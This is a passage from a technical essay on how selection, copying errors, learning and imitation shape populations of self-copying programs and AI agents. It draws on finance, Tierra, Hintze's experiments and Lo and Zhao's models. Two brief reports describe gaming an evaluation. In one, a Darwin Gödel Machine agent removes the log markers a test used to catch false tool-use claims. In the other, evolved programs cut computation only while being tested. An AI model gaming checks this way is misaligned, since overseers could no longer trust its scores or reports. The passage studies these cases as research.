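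Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended the survival result to complete markets more generally. In these markets, survival depends only on traders' discount factors and beliefs, not on their attitudes to risk. The proof requires total resources to stay within fixed bounds, and *The Market Organism* notes that the result may fail if resources grow too quickly. This makes the result less reliable for a rapidly expanding population of AI agents.

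Blume and Easley also found that the hypothesis can fail when markets are incomplete. For example, overly optimistic traders may bid up the price of an asset so far that rational traders decide to spend more now and save less. This is the rational traders' best choice, but they fall behind in wealth and eventually vanish. AI agents are likely to trade in incomplete markets too, since few could buy insurance against, say, the withdrawal of the model they rent.

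### How noise traders survive

Noise traders are investors who act on mistaken beliefs as if they were information. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1989) describes a market in which noise traders affect prices and earn higher expected returns than rational investors. The noise traders' changing opinions make the asset they trade risky, which discourages rational investors from betting heavily against them. But higher expected returns don't guarantee survival, as type C's average factor of 1.2 illustrates.

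In *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets*, De Long, Shleifer and colleagues therefore examined long-run wealth. They found that traders who misjudge how much returns vary can come to hold most of the wealth with a probability close to one, if they don't affect prices.

The Kelly criterion helps explain this. With C and D as investments, long-run growth is fastest when about a quarter of the money is in C. A rational investor who strongly dislikes risk might put only 5% there and earn 5.7% a period. One who underestimates the risk and puts in 30% earns 6.8% and gradually overtakes her, but one who puts in 60% earns only 3.4% and falls behind her. Overconfidence therefore helps an investor accumulate wealth only if she would otherwise be too cautious for the fastest growth, and only up to a point. Such caution isn't a mistake, since she may prefer safety to the largest possible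 fortune.

This argument's weak point is its assumption that prices are fixed, because traders who own most of the wealth would probably affect prices. *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2004) lets prices respond in a model where traders invest until a final date and consume only then. Pessimists and extreme optimists lose out to rational traders, but moderate optimists can drive rational traders out if both groups are more risk-averse than someone who maximises expected logarithmic wealth.

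"Moderate" can cover a wide range. With one set of values from Kogan and colleagues, the economy's true growth rate is 12% a year, and traders who believe it is anything up to about 38% outlast the rational ones. If both groups instead maximise expected logarithmic wealth, the rational traders always outlast the irrational ones.

Traders can also influence a market after losing nearly all their wealth. In an example from the same paper, a trader with almost no wealth cuts the price of a stock roughly in half. He buys claims to almost all of the stock's dividend if it is very low, and to a much smaller part otherwise. A very low dividend leaves the other traders little to live on, so even a small purchase makes claims that pay out in that case much more expensive, and the stock much less attractive by comparison.

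## Copying errors and experiments with self-copying programs

Copying errors give a less efficient type another way to last. If the more efficient type sometimes produces it by mistake, selection keeps reducing its numbers but never eliminates it. If errors are frequent enough, the more efficient type disappears.

### The replicator-mutator equation

Let wⱼ again be the number of copies that an agent of type j leaves, and let Qᵢⱼ be the probability that a copy made by type j turns out to be of type i. The copying fidelity of type j is then Qⱼⱼ. Type i's share in the next generation is

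xᵢ′ = Σⱼ Qᵢⱼ wⱼ xⱼ / w̄

This is the discrete form of the replicator-mutator equation. If copying is perfect, only the term for j = i remains, and it reduces to the replicator equation. When the types are sequences, such as genomes or programs, biologists also call it the quasispecies model, which goes back to Manfred Eigen's work in 1971. A quasispecies is the cloud of mutants that surrounds a successful sequence.

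Harris explains that with a finite number of types, the shares settle into a fixed mixture. The whole population then multiplies by the same factor each generation, which is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries Qᵢⱼwⱼ.

### How errors keep an inferior type alive

Suppose each A agent leaves w copies, of which a fraction μ turn out to be B. Each B agent leaves only w(1 − s) copies, all of them B. When s is small, it is nearly the same as A's growth advantage per generation. The numbers in the next generation are

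n_A′ = w(1 − μ)n_A

n_B′ = w(1 − s)n_B + wμn_A

The ratio of B to A stops changing when n_B/n_A = μ/(s − μ), so B's share settles at

x = μ/s

With an error rate of 0.001 and a disadvantage of 5%, B settles at 0.001/0.05, or 2%, of the population. If B starts with half the population, its share falls to about 2.6% after 100 generations, compared with 0.6% if A made no errors. Errors in the other direction make little difference, since B would settle at 1.96% if its copies also turned into A at the same rate.

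In a population capped at 10,000, copying errors create about ten new B agents each generation. There are already 200 B agents, and their number falls by about ten over the same period. Type B therefore survives, even though each lineage that starts with a copying error eventually dies out, after producing about 20 agents in total on average.

The population's average fitness at this balance is w(1 − μ), which doesn't depend on s. A more harmful error lowers its carriers' fitness more, but selection also keeps those carriers rarer, and the two effects cancel. Wilke and Adami (2003), in *Evolution of mutational robustness*, point out that biologists relied on this result for decades, often forgetting that it assumes the fastest type has no neutral (harmless) errors.

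### The error threshold

B's share, μ/s, reaches 100% when μ equals s. A's numbers multiply by w(1 − μ) each generation, while B's multiply by w(1 − s) even without new arrivals. A therefore keeps a positive share only if

μ < s

Even if each A agent leaves 5% more copies than each B agent, A disappears once copying errors turn more than 5% of A's copies into B.

The threshold limits how long a program can be. Suppose a program has L elements, such as bytes, and copying garbles each one with probability u. The chance of a perfect copy is about e^(−uL), so A survives only if

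L < −ln(1 − s)/u

With one error per million elements and a 5% advantage, A can't be longer than about 51,000 elements. If its mutants copied a tenth as fast as A, the limit would be about 2.3 million.

Beyond the threshold, A loses its share, but the population as a whole may keep growing. If no faulty copy can reproduce, however, there is no B to take over, and A goes extinct when each agent leaves fewer than one working copy on average, that is, when w(1 − μ) < 1. The founding program in Hintze's main population experiment was close to that limit. It left about 1.3 exact copies of itself on average, although a few of its altered offspring also worked.

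### Survival of the flattest

Types can also differ in how much harm errors do to them. Let b be a type's copying rate and V the fraction of its copies that work. As Wilke and Adami show, A outgrows B only if

b_A V_A > b_B V_B

If a copy contains U errors on average and a fraction α of errors are fatal, the probability that a copy has no fatal errors is V = e^(−αU). In one example, A copies 10% faster than B, but 40% of errors are fatal to A's copies and only 20% to B's. A outgrows B as long as U is below ln(1.1)/0.2, or about 0.48 errors per copy. At one error per copy, B grows faster, at 0.82 times its error-free rate, compared with 0.74 times that same rate for A.

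Biologists picture fitness as height in a landscape where similar programs lie close together. A sits on a tall, narrow peak, where most small changes sharply reduce fitness, and B sits on a lower, flatter one. Biologists call B's success over A "survival of the flattest".

Harris gives a formula for a peak shaped like a bell curve. A program has d traits, and copying errors shift each trait by a small random amount. With ν for the variance of these shifts divided by the square of the peak's width, the population's long-run growth factor is

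λ₁ = f_max [2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))]^(d/2)

where f_max is the fitness at the top. For small ν this is close to f_max e^(−d√ν/2).

Suppose programs have ten traits and a typical copying error is a tenth of the narrow peak's width and a twentieth of the broad peak's. Errors then reduce the growth factor to 61% of its maximum on the narrow peak and 78% on the broad one. The broad type wins unless its peak is more than about 22% lower than the narrow one. With 100 traits, the broad type can win even if its best members leave only a twelfth as many copies as the narrow type's best members.

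Wilke and four colleagues tested the idea in 2001 with digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves with errors and compete for resources. From each of 40 ancestors they evolved one strain at a low error rate and another at four times that rate. After 1,000 generations they picked the 12 pairs with the largest differences in speed and had the strains in each pair compete at various error rates. Without errors, the faster strain copied itself at least 50% faster than its partner, and in two pairs more than ten times faster. In all 12 pairs, the faster strain won when errors were rare and died out when they were common.

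In one pair, the winning strain changed at about 1.25 errors per copy. The researchers could predict the change by measuring how quickly each strain's average fitness fell as errors increased. Because they chose the most unequal pairs, the experiment shows that a slower strain can beat a much faster one, but not how often this would happen.

According to Wilke and Adami, even a single slow mutant of the flat type has some chance of taking over whenever the strain it would found has the higher overall growth rate, and its own copying speed has little effect on that chance. They found no clear evidence of slower-copying viruses displacing faster ones, but Harris cites a 2007 virus experiment that supports the prediction.

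### What perfect copying implies

Software can avoid all of this by copying itself exactly. With no errors, μ/s is zero and robustness has no value. Once the best existing type has taken over, selection has no variation left to act on, so any inefficiency in that type remains unless the agents learn or deliberately redesign their successors.

Selection favors more accurate copying. Errors lower average fitness from w to w(1 − μ), so a variant of A that copies perfectly gains a small advantage over the original.

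Hintze studied selection among tiny language models. Each model wrote a program that copied its weights with small random changes, and selection favoured models whose programs also contained a good strategy for catching small falling blocks and avoiding large ones. Hintze started 100 populations from each of four ancestors, which differed only in how often they changed a weight, and ran them for up to 5,000 generations. Accuracy rose only from 50% to 57–60% on average, because most changes that had any effect damaged the copying code.

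At the highest rate of change, most populations died out, but twelve stopped changing. In those twelve, nearly every working model wrote a comment marker in the middle of the line that altered the weights, so the computer ignored the rest of that line. Models with this fault left no broken offspring and took over their populations. In a later test, Hintze gave every unchanged copy a fitness of zero, and all 80 populations died out.

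### Tierra and its parasites

The biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, one of the first systems in which self-copying programs evolved freely. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes it as a simulated computer with a memory of 60,000 instructions. Ray wrote one ancestor, 80 instructions long, that could only copy itself. Programs received slices of processor time in turn. When the memory was about 80% full, the system began deleting programs, mostly the oldest and those that had made the most errors. Copying flipped about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied.

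The ancestor executed 813 instructions to make each copy after its first, and about 375 copies soon filled the memory. Shorter programs that took less time to copy themselves then appeared. The University of Delaware's Messenger reported that the shortest had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor.

Some programs became shorter by losing the code for copying. A single flipped bit could make a program miscalculate where it ended and copy only its first 45 instructions. The shortened program couldn't reproduce alone, but Tierra let programs run each other's code, so the shortened program used the copying routine of any complete program nearby. Such parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run.

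A parasite copied itself with less processor time than its host, but it couldn't replace the host because it needed the host's code. When Ray put the 45-instruction parasite together with the ancestor, both survived, and their numbers rose and fell in a stable cycle. Some 79-instruction hosts were immune, and the parasite soon died out among them, but a 51-instruction parasite could overcome this immunity. Later, "hyper-parasites" evolved. When a parasite tried to use a hyper-parasite's code, the hyper-parasite took over the parasite's processor and used it to copy itself, which eventually drove the parasites extinct.

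The less efficient ancestor could persist because its faster rival depended on it, and the rival died out once its hosts changed. The advantage of being short also depended on Tierra's settings. Selection favoured short programs if every program received equal slices of time, but Ray could remove that bias by making the slices proportional to a program's length.

### Language models that make imperfect copies

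Hintze's main population experiment measured efficiency as the number of exact copies made per unit of compute. Each program trained a small model to reproduce the program's code, and random errors in the model's output produced the mutations. The programs included 48 lines that together set the model's size and how it was trained, so a mutation could change copying slightly instead of breaking it. In every generation, 100 programs drawn at random from all the offspring received equal compute budgets.

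Copying fidelity rose from 5.5% to 92% over 16 generations. Two mutations accounted for the increase. Each deleted the line break between two of the 48 lines, which disabled both. The table shows one program at each stage.

| Program | Operations spent on own training | Offspring | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder | 15.6 trillion | 24 | 2 |
| After the first mutation | 18.5 trillion | 21 | 12 |
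| After the second mutation | 14.5 trillion | 25 | 21 |

The first mutation increased the resources needed to train the program and reduced its number of offspring, but it spread because many more of the offspring worked. The population had nearly died out before it spread, with only 7 to 12 working programs in generations 1 to 3. By the end, all 88 working programs carried both mutations.

Selection on speed alone didn't produce this improvement. In the population that a sterile mutant drove extinct, Hintze chose parents with odds inversely proportional to the resources used to train them, so the mutant could raise its odds almost without limit by using fewer. Under the fixed budget, it could have made at most 40 offspring, none of which could have reproduced.

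Hintze also followed single lineages for longer, keeping the fittest child at each step. In one lineage, fitness combined accurate copying with low computation. The training computation per copy fell from 60 trillion operations to 2.6 billion, a more than 20,000-fold reduction. That program also carried a short story that served no purpose, and two deletions shortened the story from 2,141 to 1,282 bytes. In another lineage, selected only for its skill at the block-catching task, a mutation doubled the computation needed to make a copy, and selection did not remove it.

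A third lineage carried 100 facts that had no effect on its fitness. After 300 steps, errors had altered 26 of them, and the model answered 84 of the 100 questions correctly. An agent's plan to devote resources to other goals after a race could decay in the same way if its copies weren't exact.

The main result comes from one population of 100 programs, whose models are thousands of times smaller than useful language models. Copying a larger model by training a new one takes so much computation that Hintze thinks it is infeasible at present to evolve a population of good copies this way.

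### Compact copiers and the price of computation

Hintze's experiments and Tierra both started from a designed self-copying program. The simulation in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) instead started from 524,288 random 32-byte programs and had no built-in way for them to reproduce. In each round, every program had a 1 in 64 chance of having one byte replaced at random. The simulation also joined pairs of programs end to end and ran the combined code, which sometimes copied one program over the other.

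Each program also had the task of calculating one of 32 polynomials. Before any penalty for computation, a program that passed a test on three inputs was certain to be chosen for pairing, while one that failed had a 30% chance. Solving the task gave a program more opportunities to reproduce, but it still needed its own copying code to use them.

The first successful copiers moved two bytes at a time with a long chain of instructions that filled all 32 bytes. As they spread, the number of solved tasks fell. More compact copiers then displaced them by using a single instruction that copies a whole block of memory. These needed only a few bytes, which left room for solving the task.

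This also happened without the tasks, though more slowly. Cicala and colleagues attribute it to robustness, because the compact copiers were more likely to keep working after one, four or eight random changes. When they removed the block-copying instruction, a different compact copier evolved that used a loop. It consistently took over when there were tasks, but without them the bulky copiers had still not fully disappeared after ten million rounds. An inferior type can therefore last a very long time if its rival is hard to discover or has only a small advantage.

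A further experiment charged programs for computation. The probability of being paired became

1 − Ck/512

for a program that solved its task in k steps, where 512 was the maximum and C set the price. At the highest price, C = 0.7, a program that used all 512 steps had a 30% chance of being paired, no better than one that failed the test.

As the penalty for computation rose, programs used fewer steps, mostly by adding an instruction to stop once they had the answer. The penalty didn't change how often solutions emerged. In a minority of runs, programs evolved to stop early during the test but not during pairing, where computation wasn't penalized. They did this by checking a register that was zero during pairing and usually not zero during the test.

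The simulation imposed no direct penalty for copying, so it doesn't show how one would affect the larger self-copying programs. Evolving their own copying code didn't make the programs better at the tasks. They solved more of the harder tasks when the simulation copied them exactly, so that they needed no copying code of their own.

### Theft under a limited energy supply

Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026), in *Tapes Together Strong*, used a similar simulation, except that every instruction, including those for copying, used one unit of energy. Each of 16,384 random programs received 24 units per round. Paired programs ran at the same time, and the one with more energy ran proportionally faster. A special instruction let a program take energy from its partner, but a fifth of what it took was lost.

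Suppose copying takes 11 instructions and a stealing program takes 16 units from its partner once. Ignoring the small cost of the theft instruction, a program's energy changes as follows:

| | Partner doesn't steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| Program doesn't steal | +13 | −3 |
| Program steals | +25.8 | +9.8 |

Stealing yields more energy whatever the partner does, although two thieves waste energy that both could have used. Thieves would take over if energy translated directly into copies, but in the simulations they remained a minority, even when partners met at random and had no memory of each other.

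Thieves stayed in the minority even in a test without mutations, so frequent copying errors can't be the only explanation. Jha and colleagues began that test with 1% working copiers and separately gave the theft instruction to 1% of the programs. In a larger set of runs, they varied the amount stolen and the fraction lost. Thieves averaged between 7.5% and 31% of the population, depending on the amount stolen, while the fraction lost made little difference.

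The proposed explanation is that thieves drain the energy they need to finish copying themselves. The evidence is mixed. In the test without mutations, the thieves' share fell sharply when the amount stolen rose from 16 to 32 units. In the larger set of runs, their share was 31% at 16 units and 7.5% at 24, but rose back to 30% at 64, where starvation should have been worse.

A simpler model with fixed strategies suggests that the outcome depends on the timing of reproduction. If the energy left after a pair interacts influences which program copies itself, the thieves take over. If the energy held beforehand influences which one copies itself, the immediate gain from theft comes too late to help, and the programs that don't steal take over. When the timing can also evolve, the programs that don't steal win if mutual theft lowers the pair's energy or leaves it unchanged. If mutual theft raises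 it, both strategies persist.

Location mattered more when energy was unevenly distributed. Programs that interacted only with their neighbours evolved efficient copiers in energy-rich areas, which later spread to poorer ones. In well-mixed populations, only simple copiers with little energy evolved.

All the programs, including those that didn't steal, reproduced by overwriting their partners. They also had unrestricted access to each other's memory, which ordinary computers usually prevent. Jha and colleagues haven't tested whether the results would hold without this access.

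## Agents that learn: improvement instead of replacement

In Tierra and in Hintze's populations, a program's strategy changed only when a copying error altered it. An agent that learns can improve its strategy without such an error and pass the improvement on to its copies. Its lineage then survives by adopting the better strategy, and its share of the population depends on how quickly the agent learned.

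### Matching the odds

Lo and Zhao compare learning with selection in the two-action model described earlier, where only agents that choose the right action leave copies. Suppose customers in each generation want either code or text, and every agent has to prepare for one in advance. If customers want code with probability p, it is best for a fraction p of the lineage to prepare for code. Lo and Zhao call this probability matching.

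If a fraction f prepares for code instead, the lineage's growth regret, or the expected logarithmic growth it loses per generation, is

R(f) = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true odds and the odds the lineage acts on, the same quantity that measures a trader's mistaken beliefs in Blume and Easley's survival index. When f is close to p,

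R(f) ≈ (f − p)² / (2p(1 − p))

so halving a small gap cuts the loss to about a quarter.

Suppose customers used to want code half the time but now want it 80% of the time. A lineage that still sends half its members to code loses about 0.193 a generation. If it sent 70% of them, it would lose 0.026, and at 75% only 0.007.

If a rival lineage already sends 80% of its members to code, its average growth advantage is also 0.193. Without learning, the old lineage falls from half the population to 1% in about 24 generations.

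### Selection, learning and search

Lo and Zhao start from a change of this kind. An "adapted" lineage already has the new best behaviour, while a "maladapted" one still has the old behaviour. They compare three mechanisms:

- Under Darwinian evolution, neither lineage changes its behaviour. The population adapts only as the adapted lineage gains share.
- Under Lamarckian evolution, the maladapted lineage also learns. Each generation it closes a fraction λ of the gap between its behaviour and the best one, and its copies inherit the improvement.
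- Under agent-directed evolution, the maladapted lineage also tries out n variants of itself each generation. Each variant closes a random fraction of the gap, up to a maximum of ρ. An evaluator picks the best variant, which then learns in the same way as before.

They measure progress by the growth regret of the whole population, which depends only on its members' average behaviour. In the long run, the logarithm of this regret falls by the following amount per generation:

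| Mechanism | Adaptation rate |
|---|---|
| Darwinian | 2Δ |
| Lamarckian | −2 ln(1 − λ) |
| Agent-directed | −2 ln(1 − λ) + 2Gₙ(ρ) |

Here Δ is the maladapted lineage's initial regret, and Gₙ(ρ) is the average amount by which the best of n variants lowers the logarithm of the gap. The factor of 2 appears because regret shrinks with the square of the gap.

With learning, the long-run rate no longer depends on Δ. The adapted lineage loses its advantage as the learners improve, so selection weakens. Slow learning can therefore delay the population's adaptation. In the code and text example, selection alone eventually cuts regret by 32% a generation. Learning is faster only if it closes more than 17.5% of the gap each generation, which follows from Lo and Zhao's condition λ > 1 − e^(−Δ). If learning closes only 5%, regret eventually falls by less than 10% a generation, because selection takes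 a long time to remove a lineage that is only slightly wrong.

Learning helps most when the better type starts out rare. Under selection alone, the expected time to adapt grows like ln(1/q₀)/Δ as the adapted lineage's starting share, q₀, shrinks. In the example, each tenfold reduction in that share adds about 12 generations. Lo and Zhao call this delay the seed penalty. A learning lineage avoids it and takes about the same time to adapt even if no agent starts with the better behaviour.

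Lo and Zhao also ran 200,000 simulations in which the best behaviour changed from 40% to 60% and only one agent in 10,000 was adapted at the start. Learning closed 10% of the gap per generation, and a variant could close up to half of it. The table shows the average number of generations before regret fell to a given fraction of its starting value.

| Regret remaining | Selection only | With learning | Learning and 1 variant | Learning and 10 variants |
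|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 125 | 11 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 145 | 22 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
| 0.1% | 160 | 33 | 9.0 | 5.2 |

Trying a single variant makes adaptation more than three times as fast as learning alone, but trying ten doesn't double the speed again. If one variant could close the whole gap (ρ = 1), the gain from search would be

Gₙ(1) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n

which grows without limit, though slowly. If ρ is below 1, the gain can't exceed −ln(1 − ρ). In the simulations this ceiling is 0.69, and a single variant already contributes 0.31.

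When variants use compute, trying more of them eventually stops being worthwhile. Suppose each variant uses 5% as much compute as a round of learning, and learning closes 10% of the gap. An agent then adapts with the least compute by trying nine variants if one can close the whole gap, five if one can close at most half, and three if one can close at most a fifth. It should therefore try fewer variants on harder problems, where extra attempts add little.

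The model makes search look easier than it often is. Every variant moves at least slightly toward the best behaviour, whereas in Hintze's block-catching population, most changes that had any effect damaged the copying code. An evaluator could reject harmful variants, but agents that produced mostly harmful ones would have to try many more. Learning and searching also don't reduce the number of copies that agents in the model leave.

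### How much share a learner keeps

Lo and Zhao don't calculate what share of the population a learning lineage ends up with in a particular case, but their model implies an answer. In the code and text example, suppose the old lineage closes 20% of the gap each generation. After t generations it sends

fₜ = 0.8 − 0.3 × 0.8ᵗ

of its members to code. Its regret is 0.193 in the first generation, then 0.128, 0.085, 0.057 and so on. The sum is the adapted rival's average cumulative advantage, and it approaches about 0.57. Because this total is finite, the learning lineage keeps a positive share. If it starts with half the population, it typically settles near 1/(1 + e^0.57), or 36%.

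| Gap closed per generation | Total regret | Typical final share |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | unlimited | 0% |
| 1% | 10.5 | 0.003% |
| 5% | 2.1 | 11% |
| 10% | 1.1 | 25% |
| 20% | 0.57 | 36% |
| 50% | 0.27 | 43% |

The slowest learner keeps a positive share only in theory. In a population of 10,000, a share of 0.003% is less than one agent, so the lineage would probably die out before it had learned enough.

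The table uses the average cumulative advantage, but the outcome also depends on what customers happen to want in the early generations, when the two lineages still behave differently. If the learner closes 20% of the gap per generation, it ends up with between 17% and 60% of the population in about two thirds of cases. In the worst case for the learner, where customers want code every time, it keeps 11%. Lo and Zhao prove more generally that if the gaps add up to a finite total over all generations, the log-odds of the two lineages can shift only by a limited amount, whatever the environment does.

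A lineage that had the right behaviour from the start may gain little from it. With the settings of Lo and Zhao's simulations, learning without search would typically raise the adapted lineage's share of the population only from 0.010% to about 0.015%. Nearly all agents in other lineages learn the same behaviour, so they still make up almost the whole population. Under selection alone, the adapted lineage would have taken over.

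The model also assumes that learning closes a fixed fraction of the gap, however small the gap becomes. An agent that has to estimate p from what customers wanted in past generations can't do this indefinitely. After t generations its typical error is proportional to 1/√t, so its expected regret is about 1/(2t). These losses add up to roughly ½ ln t, which grows without limit. The lineage therefore eventually loses its whole share to a rival that knew p from the start, but falling from half the population to 1% takes on the order of 10,000 generations.

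### Learning from a flawed test

An agent may also learn from an evaluator that rewards the wrong behaviour, such as one whose target is 70% code when 80% would be best. Lo and Zhao show that regret measured against the evaluator's target falls as fast as it would with a correct target, and that trying more variants makes it fall faster. But the lineage's true regret never disappears, and in this example it settles at 0.026 a generation.

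So learning delays the lineage's extinction but doesn't prevent it. If the lineage closes 20% of the gap to the wrong target each generation, it falls from half the population to 1% in about 150 generations, compared with 24 if it doesn't learn. The population still adapts eventually, because the lineage with the right behaviour keeps gaining share, but in the long run the population's regret falls by only about 5% a generation. If the wrong target were closer to the right one, the correction would be even slower.

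Selection can make this correction only if some lineage already behaves correctly. If every agent learns from the same flawed test, they all end up behaving alike, and selection has no differences to act on. Selection also moves the population toward whatever behavior leaves the most copies. In the model, leaving the most copies is the true objective by definition, but the developers of real agents usually want something else, such as honest work, which selection for copying wouldn't restore.

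Lo and Zhao use the Darwin Gödel Machine as an example of the problem. Its agents modify their own code and keep the changes that score well. One test checked the agents' logs for markers to detect whether they had falsely claimed to use tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers.

### Imitating more successful agents

Agents can also improve by copying each other. Suppose that no agent reproduces or shuts down, but each occasionally compares its payoff with that of a randomly chosen agent. If the other agent did better, it switches to that agent's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. Let xᵢ be the share of agents using strategy i and πᵢ its payoff. The strategy gains users from worse strategies and loses users to better ones, so with a suitable unit of time

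dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ xᵢxⱼ(πᵢ − πⱼ) = xᵢ(πᵢ − π̄)

where π̄ is the average payoff. This is the replicator equation with payoffs in place of growth rates.

*Why Imitate, and if so, How?* (Schlag, 1994) derives this rule from the question of how an agent should imitate if it sees the result of one other agent in each round. Schlag considered only rules that raise an agent's expected payoff however agents are matched, and found that this one outperforms the others. He claimed only that the replicator equation approximates a large population of such imitators in the short run. He later extended the result to repeated choices among actions with uncertain payoffs.

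According to *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (Mertikopoulos and Viossat, 2022), two other rules lead to the same equation without comparing the copying agent's payoff with that of the agent it copies. In one, an agent copies a randomly chosen agent with a probability that rises linearly with that agent's payoff. In the other, the probability falls linearly with the copying agent's own payoff, so agents with lower payoffs switch more often.

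In another derivation, from 2005, agents average their payoffs over many games against the whole population before they compare results. *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (2024) contrasts this with imitation based on each agent's latest payoff, which depends partly on luck.

An inferior strategy's share can therefore follow the same curve whether its users die out or switch. A record of which strategies are in use can't distinguish the two cases, but a record of descent can. Suppose A agents outgrow B agents by s and B agents also switch to A's strategy at a rate of h whenever they meet an A agent. If x is the share of agents still using B's strategy, then

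dx/dt = −(s + h) x(1 − x)

The lineage founded by the B agents loses share only through those members that haven't yet switched. If it starts with a share of x₀, it ends up with

1 − (1 − x₀)^(h/(s + h))

If the lineage starts with half the population, it ends with 29% of it when imitation is as strong as selection, 46% when imitation is nine times as strong, and 7% when imitation is one ninth as strong.

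### Switching rules that keep inferior strategies alive

Agents that only imitate can't adopt a strategy nobody uses. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011), in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, studied populations whose members can also try unused strategies. They required four things of the way agents switch:

- Switching rates change smoothly with payoffs and shares.
- Strategies with higher payoffs tend to grow.
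- The population comes to rest only when no agent could do better by switching.
- If an unused strategy would be the best one available, some agents start to use it.

Hofbauer and Sandholm proved that for every switching rule that meets these conditions, there is a game in which a strictly dominated strategy survives from most starting points, even though the conditions seem like modest requirements for sensible agents.

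Their simplest example is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a loss subtracts more points than a win adds, so the mix of strategies never settles. They add a fourth strategy, a "feeble twin" that plays like scissors but always scores slightly less. When paper is common, scissors and the twin both score much higher than paper, and paper users switch to either one. Because agents can find the twin without meeting anyone who uses it, it keeps gaining users even when it is rare. If agents only imitated others, the twin would gain users in proportion to its share, and its small disadvantage would eventually eliminate it.

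The disadvantage doesn't have to be tiny. Hofbauer and Sandholm simulated agents that pick a strategy at random and switch to it with a probability proportional to how much more it earns than their current one. A win paid 1, a tie 0 and a loss −2. The twin kept returning to at least 10% of the population when it earned up to 0.31 less than scissors, and to at least 1% when it earned up to 0.66 less. When agents instead compared the strategy's payoff with the population's average, the twin reached 10% only if its disadvantage was at most 0.14.

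A small departure from pure imitation can be enough for the twin to survive. In another simulation, it survived with a rule that was nine tenths imitation and one tenth direct evaluation. *Why Learning Doesnt Add Up* reaches the related conclusion that even a very small chance of agents using a different learning rule can change which equilibrium a population selects.

However, the twin survives only because the payoffs keep changing. Once a population that meets the four conditions stops changing, no dominated strategy is left. An agent that realised the twin was always worse than scissors would also stop using it. Hofbauer and Sandholm agree, but point out that agents in a large, complicated game may not know enough about the payoffs to recognise a dominated strategy. Capable AI agents might recognise more dominated strategies than the simple agents in these models do.

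Mertikopoulos and Viossat show that imitation can also protect an inferior strategy, even in a game with fixed payoffs. Suppose an agent that meets someone with its own strategy looks once more for someone different. It then adopts the other agent's strategy with a probability proportional to that agent's payoff. Users of a common strategy meet their own kind more often, so they get more second chances to find an alternative. If B earns a fraction r of what A earns, and r is above one half, B's share settles at

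x = (2r − 1)/(1 + r)

A strategy that earns 10% less than its rival then keeps 42% of the population, because agents don't compare the new strategy's payoff with their own. If they did, no A agent would switch to B, and B would disappear. Mertikopoulos and Viossat find that rules that include this comparison can still preserve dominated strategies, but only in games where the population keeps cycling.

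Imitation can also favour common strategies. If agents tend to copy what most agents they meet are doing, a slightly inferior strategy that starts with a clear majority can drive out the better one.

How strongly agents respond to payoffs also matters when a mixture of other strategies is always better than the inferior one but no single strategy is. Hofbauer and Weibull (1996), in *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies*, found that a property they call convex monotonicity is sufficient and essentially necessary for eliminating dominated strategies. Roughly, each additional unit of payoff must raise a strategy's growth rate by at least as much as the previous one did. Otherwise, as Viossat explains, a strategy dominated only by a mixture survives in some games.

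The earlier example of code and text specialists shows why. A specialist's payoff is 4 half the time and 0 otherwise, while a generalist always gets 1.9. If growth depended on the square root of the payoff, each specialist would average 1 and the generalist about 1.4. The generalist would then take over, although the specialists' average payoff is higher.

### What prevents conversion

Agents may know that their lineage's strategy is inferior and still be unable to replace it without making fewer copies. Suppose that in the code and text example, each generation of learning closes 20% of the gap but reduces the number of copies by 5%. Over 15 generations, this reduction adds about 0.77 to the rival's cumulative advantage, and the learner's typical final share falls from 36% to about 21%. If the reduction were permanent, the lineage would lose its whole share even with perfect behaviour. It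 does better to stop learning after those 15 generations, since the remaining gap lowers its growth by only about 0.03% per generation.

A rival can delay conversion by keeping its methods secret. If the old lineage needs ten generations to find out what its rival is doing, and then closes 20% of the gap per generation, it typically keeps about 8% of the population. A rival that sells its services can't hide all its behaviour, but it can keep its weights and instructions private. Imitating the output alone may transfer only part of the advantage. This happened when Hintze trained a very small model on its parent's text, though a better-equipped imitator might do better.

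Hardware can limit how much of a lineage can convert. Suppose the old lineage's machines can run only enough copies of the code-writing software for 75% of its members to prepare for code. It then keeps losing 0.007 a generation and falls from half the population to 1% in about 560 generations. This is slow enough that the lineage could replace its machines first, if it can afford to. An agent that rents its hardware may be able to switch at once, while one that owns older chips has to sell them or wait until they wear out. Owning hardware, which protected type B from rising rents in the earlier example, can therefore also delay its conversion.

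Some strategies are hard to give up because they are part of what an agent values. An agent can usually replace a slow copying routine without losing anything it cares about. But if it wants to be honest or to look after people who can't pay, dropping that behaviour would defeat its purpose. It can still adopt its rival's copying routine and chips, which leaves only the disadvantage that comes from pursuing the goal itself. If that disadvantage is small, the agent's type loses share only slowly, like the earlier type that used 1% of its compute for other goals.

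If some members of such a lineage gave up the goal, they would outgrow the rest. The lineage could then hold a large share of the population indefinitely, while the share of agents still pursuing the goal fell towards zero.

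## Agents that design their successors

An agent can write its own successor instead of copying itself. The successor may be more or less efficient than its designer, and better or worse at designing a successor of its own. The lineage's prospects depend on both traits, but its present fitness reflects only efficiency.

### A tree of programs

Harris represents this process as a tree. Each program proposes successors, and Qₙₘ is the probability that a successor proposed by program m is program n. Every program has one place in the tree and one possible designer, so a lineage never returns to an earlier design. Even an exact copy gets its own place. Harris considers a return practically impossible because there are so many programs. The number of different programs that fit into a terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits.

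A program's fitness, fₘ, is the amount of compute that people allocate to its successors. A program that often crashes before proposing a successor has a lower fitness. If yₘ agents run program m, then the number that run its successor n in the next generation is

yₙ′ = Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ

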